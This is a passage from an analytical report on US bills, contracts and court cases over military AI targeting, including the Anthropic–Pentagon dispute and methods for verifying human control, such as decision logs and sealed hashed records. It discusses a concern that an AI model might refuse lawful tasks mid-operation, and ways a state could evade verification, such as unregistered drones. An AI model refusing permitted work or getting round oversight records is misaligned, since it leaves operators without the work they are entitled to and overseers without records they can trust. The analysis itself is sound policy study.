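The effect of the second ban depends on what counts as authorisation. If a commander's decision to send a loitering munition to search a valley for rocket launchers is enough, the ban would change little. If a person must approve each target, the ban would end that use of the munition. It would also need an exception for a ship defending itself against a mass of crewed aircraft, when nobody has time to approve each shot. In either case, the ban would not cover a program that only recommends targets, because a person authorises the strike.

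Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would restrict fully autonomous weapons and require senior Pentagon officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. The approval requirement could cover decision-support software if acting on its recommendation counts as such an action. Senior approval is an effective check when requests are rare, but with 1,000 targets in a day, the officials would face a backlog, as would one person supervising twelve drones. The bill would also ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. This would limit decision support, because planners choose those targets long before anyone considers a launch.

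Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act would require a designated commander to keep ultimate authority over any use of force involving an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI. The Pentagon would have to record how its staff made decisions and selected targets, and review weapons before developing or fielding them and again after significant changes to the AI. Staff who reported misuse or safety concerns would have legal protection and could remain anonymous. That protection might have more effect than the clause on authority, because existing doctrine already makes commanders responsible, while an analyst who thinks a targeting program is unsafe may fear that reporting it would harm her career. However, the bill's main duties apply to weapons, so they might not cover a headquarters program that proposes buildings as targets for ordinary guided bombs.

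### Checking AI's targets against other sources

A House bill by Representatives Tom Barrett, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs directly addresses decision support. It would require the Pentagon, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets using sources that do not use AI. This would prevent a model from confirming its own mistake or another model's. A force could also count the verifications, so if software proposed 300 buildings as targets, an inspector could ask for 300 records.

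The bill might still not have protected the school at Minab. Staff had entered the site into Maven, so the Pentagon could argue that AI had not generated the target. Even if the duty applied, an officer might have met it by consulting the military database, which people had compiled but which contained the original mistake. Requiring a recent image or a second source with a different origin would fix this, but each target would take longer to check.

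The five-year limit has a purpose, since software may improve and Congress would have to look at the evidence before renewing the duty. But the duty could also lapse through inaction, just when forces have come to rely on the software most.

### The Senate defence bill

The text with the best chance of becoming law is in the Senate's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill on defence policy. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision requiring "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the wording to a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.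 The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted the provision.

The draft would turn the directive's review process and its standard of appropriate human judgement into law. It would make that standard more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or stop it. The system would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. AI could play no part in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it could still help to target one.

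O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the president's order to update the directive, by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain". They are broadly right about the override, because a statute would prevail over any update that conflicted with it. But they overstate how far the amendment would keep humans involved. The directive has never required a human in the loop, and a supervisor who has ten seconds for each proposal is still supervising. The requirement for a means of intervention could have more effect. A strict reading of it would rule out a drone that keeps searching for targets after losing its communications link.

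Other parts of the draft are weaker than they appear. One clause requires systems to comply with Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. The office that would have to test the systems against realistic opponents faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

| Proposal | Main mechanism | Software that only recommends targets |
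|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Bans lethal strikes by autonomous systems without human authorisation | Outside the ban on strikes |
| Gillibrand | Senior approval for high-consequence actions | Possibly covered; banned for nuclear targeting |
| Schiff | Commander's authority, records, reviews, whistleblower protection | Probably covered only as part of a weapon |
| Barrett, Beyer and Jacobs | Verification from non-AI sources for five years | Covered |
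| Senate defence bill | Supervision, intervention, records, testing, incident reports | Possibly covered, since the rules extend to military AI as well as weapons |

*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) concludes that important gaps remain in Congress's efforts to protect civilians. The Minab case supports this conclusion, because only one of these proposals clearly covers software that recommends targets.

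None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. The Senate committee had approved its defence bill by 18 votes to nine in June, but Kelly himself voted against it because of its cost and what he saw as a lack of transparency. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Congress was still negotiating a final version on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*), and no agreed text seems to have appeared in the following week. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) projected that Democrats would control both chambers in the new Congress. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse. Their sponsors will find it easier to reintroduce them, but a president who opposes limits could veto them.

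### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

A supplier can write limits into a contract much faster than Congress can legislate them. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of how Anthropic did this and what followed.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

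In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he said that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The company also said that abandoning these limits would contradict its founding purpose.

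Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 extended the demand by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

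Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesman said that month that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If so, the immediate dispute was more about who could rule out these uses of Claude than about whether the Pentagon intended them. But "human involvement" can mean much less than a person approving each strike, so the two sides may also have disagreed about which weapons the ban covered.

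Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Both gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude, so the model was still in use inside Maven when the war with Iran began on 28 February. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. On 4 March, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing contract language.

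### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The first statute defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would or could do so. The company cannot alter a model or switch it off after delivering it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

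Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had done so without first giving it a fair hearing. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks it considered necessary and within the contract. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges saw no reason to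 doubt the company's noble intentions. They were concerned that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation and cause it to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the first statute, which requires a bad motive, but held that the second statute does not require one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

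The majority's evidence was thin. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two main items. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. Lin described what seem to be the same incidents differently. In her account, the refusals involved the ordinary commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. She also said an Anthropic executive had questioned one military use of Claude, but Amodei then confirmed the company had no objection.

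Still, the majority asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, and it deferred to the government on national security. The fear has some basis. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid certain tasks, and no set of tests can cover every request an officer might make in battle. A model could refuse a lawful order even if nobody at the company touched it after delivery. But any language model with safety training could do the same. Anthropic stood out because it openly disagreed about permitted uses, and a company with similar doubts could avoid standing out by hiding them.

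The two rulings do not conflict. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the California ruling blocks the wider bans on federal use and on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. The difference affects how much a company could lose by refusing the Pentagon. Suppose a company sells $200 million of AI a year to the Pentagon, $1 billion to contractors for defence work and $4 billion to the same contractors for other purposes. If the Pentagon only bought elsewhere, the company would lose $200 million a year. It would lose $1.2 billion under the exclusion that the appeals court upheld, and $5.2 billion under Hegseth's original order.

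On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It made a related argument, warning that companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

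### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal as the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published allows all lawful purposes but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In April, Google reportedly agreed to any lawful use of its models for classified work. Its contract is said to state that the models are not meant for autonomous weapons or target selection without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no veto over lawful operations.

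These terms differ from Anthropic's mainly in who can change them. Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same if the Pentagon had changed its own rules, but OpenAI's clause depends on those rules and would forbid less if a revised directive required less human control. Google's mention of target selection is unusual because it covers decision support, but the word "appropriate" gives the Pentagon as much discretion there as it does in the directive.

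OpenAI also relied on a technical "safety layer" around its models. In an internal memo later published by the press, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". But a working filter can stop a forbidden request even if the supplier never sees it, which a contract clause cannot do. The filter also carries a legal risk, because if it blocked something that the Pentagon thought the contract allowed, the appeals court's reasoning about Claude would seem to apply to OpenAI too.

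Anthropic's terms were stricter but also had gaps. Claude's use in work on targets in the war with Iran apparently did not count as lethal autonomous warfare, because people approved the strikes. Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. Neither of the company's two prohibitions would have prevented the use of a language model on a target list that included a school.

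### Whether a company should limit an army

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the argument more carefully. It says that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A company allowed to forbid the use of its technology in autonomous weapons might later refuse to help defend an ally whose government it dislikes.

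The usual reply is that declining to sell something is different from commanding an army. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Similarly, a truck manufacturer that certifies a vehicle for ten tonnes does not control the army's logistics. An army that wants to carry 15 tonnes can buy a different truck, and it is better off knowing the limit before the convoy leaves.

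This reply is convincing when the limit is clear in advance and the military has alternatives, but not if a supplier can intervene in the middle of an operation. An account by the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, supports the department on this point. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. An officer under missile attack should not have to wait for a company to answer. A fixed prohibition sounds stricter, but it would be less intrusive than an exception that depends on the company's permission.

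The reply would also be weaker if only one company could supply what the military needs, but Hegseth himself said that was not the case. The appeal to voters counts against the Pentagon as well as Anthropic, because voters cannot read the revised targeting doctrine and Congress has not decided how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. Allowing "any lawful use" therefore leaves most of that decision to the department that wants the weapon. Congress has a far better claim than Anthropic to set the limit, but until it does, a supplier's refusal at least draws public attention to the question.

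Supplier limits are a poor substitute for law. A company can drop them when it needs money or a new chief executive takes over, and they apply only to its own product. If three of four suppliers accept every lawful use, the military can still do what the fourth prohibits by using another supplier's model, though that model may be less capable.

### The June memorandum

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, which also ordered the update to the directive, reduces suppliers' power to withhold or disable AI systems that national security agencies use. It binds those agencies rather than the companies, so it works mainly through government purchasing. Agencies have reason to reject contracts that let a supplier suspend service over a disputed use, and to prefer models that run on the government's own computers.

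The change would matter more for some suppliers than for others. Anthropic already could not switch off a model it had delivered, so the memorandum took little practical power from it. A company that runs its model on its own servers would lose more, because it can block a request or cut off a customer. Every supplier can still refuse to sell, unless the government compels it under a law such as the Defense Production Act, but after the designation a supplier that refuses may lose far more than one contract.

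The policy has a good military reason, since no commander should depend on software that a company might turn off during a battle. But the power to disable a system is also a safeguard. Suppose a supplier discovers that its latest update makes a targeting program mistake ambulances for rocket launchers. If it hosts the program, it could suspend the update within the hour, but if it has handed over a copy and given up any right to intervene, it can only warn the Pentagon and hope that the warning reaches every unit.

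The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which suggests a remedy. A contract could require the supplier to report a dangerous fault within a day, and require the military to suspend the affected function until a named officer has cleared it. The military would then control the shutdown and would have to explain any failure to carry it out.

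## Whether compliance can be checked

Contracts, statutes and treaties can limit delegation only if somebody can tell whether the armed forces have complied, which is unusually hard. Some drones can either wait for a person's approval or attack without it, and the difference may be one software setting. The airframe, camera, warhead and crater are the same either way, so somebody who films the strike can't tell which setting the drone was using.

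*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) identified this problem early. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains why inspecting the software in advance would not solve it. Armed forces would refuse to let foreigners inspect their code, and even if an inspector found no autonomous mode, technicians could upload one soon afterwards. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check because weapon mounts and bomb bays are visible, but about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

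### Reviews and tests before fielding

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but has its own review. The most important part of that review, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), is a test of compliance with the law of war. Such a review can stop a weapon that nobody could use lawfully, but it can't show how forces will use an approved weapon. Outsiders who never see the review can't judge how careful it was. Like the directive, the review might not cover a program that only recommends targets.

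Pentagon lawyers now have a target time for some of these reviews. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the fielding of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov reports that legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the required information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy on 5 November, but none of the changes listed by Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, affects the ten-day target.

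The case for haste is strongest in defence against drones, and ten days may be plenty of time to review a jammer. It may be too short for an interceptor that picks its own targets, because the lawyers would need to know how often it mistakes a light aircraft for a drone. If nobody has tested that, the file won't contain the answer. Directive 3000.09 exempts many supervised defensive weapons from its senior review, so the legal review matters more for them. Under the memorandum, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. ExecutiveGov mentions no similar duty for an official who approves one, so approving is the easier choice.

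Testing shows how often a weapon made mistakes under the conditions the testers chose, but an update to its model can make those results obsolete. Suppose the old model misidentified one vehicle in 100 and the new one misidentifies three. If engineers retest on 100 vehicles, there is about a one-in-five chance that the new model will make no more than one mistake and look as good as the old one. With 1,000 vehicles and a limit of ten mistakes, that chance is close to zero. Even a large retest won't show whether the model misidentifies ambulances if none are included.

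The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does much of the independent checking in the United States. Congress created it in 1983 after years of weapons failures. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that it lost more than half its staff and removed 99 programmes from its oversight list.

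The GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the changes had affected its testing, according to Military Times' article of the same title (2026).

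In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its leaders said the office had continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do everything the law requires of it. A staff that small makes it less likely that anyone independent would notice a faulty weapon, though it doesn't prove that one has reached troops.

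### What a log would have to contain

Reviews and tests can't show whether a person decided on a particular strike, so checking this requires records made at the time. If two officers approved strikes in the same second, an ordinary log would show only each officer's name, the time and the word "approved". A fuller log could show how the two decisions differed.

| Log entry | Officer A | Officer B |
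|---|---|---|
| Recommendation opened | 14:02:10 | 14:10:31 |
| Own identification, before seeing the software's label | "Radar truck, fairly sure" | None |
| Images opened | Wide view from that morning | Cropped view, undated |
| Source independent of the software | New drone footage | None |
| Harm estimate and no-strike list | Both opened | Neither opened |
| Date of the evidence behind the label | Shown: same day | Shown: seven years old |
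| Checks the software did not run | Shown: outdated records | Shown: outdated records |
| Proposals waiting | 4 | 212 |
| Approved | 14:10:52 | 14:10:52 |

Officer B approved after 21 seconds without opening any independent source, which is strong evidence that the approval was a reflex. The log is weaker evidence that Officer A reviewed her target properly, because she could have opened every window without reading anything. Planting known mistakes, as described earlier, would help to show whether she did. The order of the log entries also matters, because an officer who identifies a target after seeing the software's label may just be copying it.

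Before the Minab strike, some staff wrongly believed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence. The entries on old evidence and missing checks address that mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites two people familiar with Palantir's contracts, who said that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. An on-screen note that nobody had checked the record's age might have corrected the staff's belief.

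The number of proposals waiting gives Officer B some protection because it shows investigators that her superiors gave her more than she could properly review. The Senate defence bill would require records of the data and logic behind a system's choice of targets, but those records alone would not show how carefully an officer considered the targets.

### Sealed records

The force keeps these logs, so it could rewrite one after a bad strike. Gubrud and Altmann, who belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, propose a way to expose such changes without revealing military secrets. It would work as follows:

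1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands she gave, a video of her hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A program converts the record into a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone altered even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, stores the code and the time. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the drone, which also records when the weapon fired.
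4. An international organisation collects the codes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, when a record is no longer useful to the enemy, the organisation asks for it and computes the code again. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the glass box stored its code.

The command must be timed earlier than the shot, and the code on the drone shows that it was in contact with the station. The organisation could ask about attacks chosen at random or about suspicious ones, such as those where the reaction was too fast for any person. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record remote attacks and hashing software is widely used.

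A hash shows only that a record has not changed. The record could have been misleading from the start if, for example, a force filmed an officer pressing a button that has no effect. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command. They also want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment. A sealed record could show what information was on the screen, but not whether the commander used it.

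A state could also keep some drones out of the scheme. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine have both fielded more than a million drones. Glass boxes may add little to the price of a large armed drone, but registering and inspecting a million cheap ones would be a huge task.

One-way attack drones destroy their onboard recorders on impact. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before impact, but jamming may cut the link at that moment. A force that had broken the rules could then blame jamming for the missing data, just as an honest force would. If the operator had marked the target before the link failed, the station's record could still prove that she chose it.

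The scheme also can't stop a force from complying for years and then switching to autonomous attacks on the first day of a major war. In their 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they add that inspections and national intelligence should make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. That is plausible for large swarms but less so for simple weapons, since hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home, as Kallenborn notes. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and he considers a lack of political will the main obstacle.

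Sealed records could be useful even without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes as a confidence-building measure. A government could also send them to its own inspector general or legislature, which would make it harder for a commander to change a record before an inquiry.

### Inquiries after a strike

Investigators without access to the attacker's records have to use other evidence to judge whether drones operated autonomously. Kallenborn suggests looking at how fast the drones reacted, how many flew at once and what their wreckage contains. Hundreds of drones that adapt together to events are unlikely to have a human operator each, though drones on pre-programmed routes can look similar. He considers the absence of a specialised AI chip in the wreckage strong evidence that a drone could not operate autonomously, but the presence of one proves little.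 He also considers it strong evidence of autonomy if a drone has no means of receiving commands, but a person may still have chosen the target before launch, as with the Russian Molniya drone. Sophisticated military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

Disputes over how a weapon was used can remain unresolved. For example, a UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology.

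An internal inquiry can establish much more than outside observers can. The officials who investigated Minab could trace the neglected 2019 warning because they had records that outsiders could not have examined.

But the Pentagon has lost much of its capacity for this work. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found in an evaluation published in May that the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives in its civilian-harm plan by February 2025 and was due to start using a shared database of incidents that October. The Army then stopped funding the database, and many of the staff left or moved to other work. By April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the plan, so work on it had largely stopped, though no one had formally cancelled it.

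The Defense Department's inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with a civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires, and recommended a plan to ensure that it did. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the plan was needed. The Joint Staff said the department was still meeting its legal duties, but gave the inspector general no additional evidence.

The Pentagon's main centre for civilian protection went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab (*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026). In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation, after the campaign had used 13,629 munitions. Airwars, a British monitoring group, has recorded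 hundreds of incidents in Iran. Not all its reports prove American responsibility, but they suggest that one investigation is too few. Without a shared database, the Pentagon will struggle to find out whether strikes on AI-recommended targets go wrong more often than other strikes.

The centre has developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool within Maven gave civilians a better layer of protection. Such tools could help a small staff examine more targets, but the 97% figure does not measure how many schools the assistant found.

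### Inspection between states

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked alike. A treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors used a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. No equivalent measurement exists for AI. Researchers can partly reverse-engineer a neural network, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

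Newer verification methods mostly suit larger systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks on large-scale AI, using tools such as on-chip monitoring and network taps. These might help enforce a rule on the large language models that military planners use. But the paper notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, which could include recognising a tank.

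The political record is also discouraging. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements dating from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The analysis came from a two-day research event, so its categories may need refining. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-party agreements. Altmann would prefer an international body like the one for chemical weapons.

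Even imperfect inspection could help to sustain restraint. In the repeated game described earlier, if inspectors discover secret delegation with probability *q* each year, cheating does not pay as long as

*q* ≥ (1 − *w*) / (2*w*)

where *w* is how much each year counts compared with the year before. If *w* is 0.8, a one-in-eight chance of discovery each year is enough. If *w* is 0.5, the chance must be one in two. The formula ignores false alarms, which could make a state delegate in response to cheating that never happened.

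If every attack were in the register, and one in 50 had a record showing that it lacked a human decision, inspectors who checked only seven records at random would have about a 13% chance of finding such an attack. But as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, a cheat will try to use whichever method is least likely to be caught. Here that would mean using unregistered drones, whose attacks would not appear in any sample of the register.

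### Rules that work without inspectors

Some rules affect what armies do even though nobody inspects for violations. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann listed several bans that states regularly respected without any formal compliance measures, including those on blinding lasers, expanding bullets and fragments that X-rays can't detect. The laser ban has a problem of definition similar to the one for autonomous weapons, because it covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently but not range finders that might do so by accident.

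The ban on blinding lasers probably lasted partly because armies gave up little by accepting it, since a soldier within range of a blinding laser is often within range of a gun too. Violations would also leave evidence, because doctors could examine the victims' eyes. Autonomous weapons differ in both respects. Autonomy offers a large advantage when communications are jammed, and a wound doesn't show whether a person or a machine chose the target. A narrow ban on weapons that select people as targets would be more like the laser ban, but Ukraine already has a drone that looks for infantry.

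The ban on biological weapons shows the risk of relying on revulsion alone. The Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Wan and colleagues note that governments later tried to add a verification system, but major powers blocked it in 2001.

The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions take a middle course on checking compliance. Member states must report on the banned weapons they are eliminating and pass laws to punish violations, while a network of campaign groups publishes its own reports on compliance. Gubrud and Altmann want similar monitoring for autonomous weapons, along with national laws that oblige soldiers and citizens to report violations.

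Insiders may be the most useful source for such a monitor. Officers gave a journalist their account of how reviewers used Lavender, and anonymous officials supplied much of what the public knows about Minab. Legal protection for insiders would cost much less than a million glass boxes, but it would help least in countries where people can be imprisoned for speaking to a journalist.
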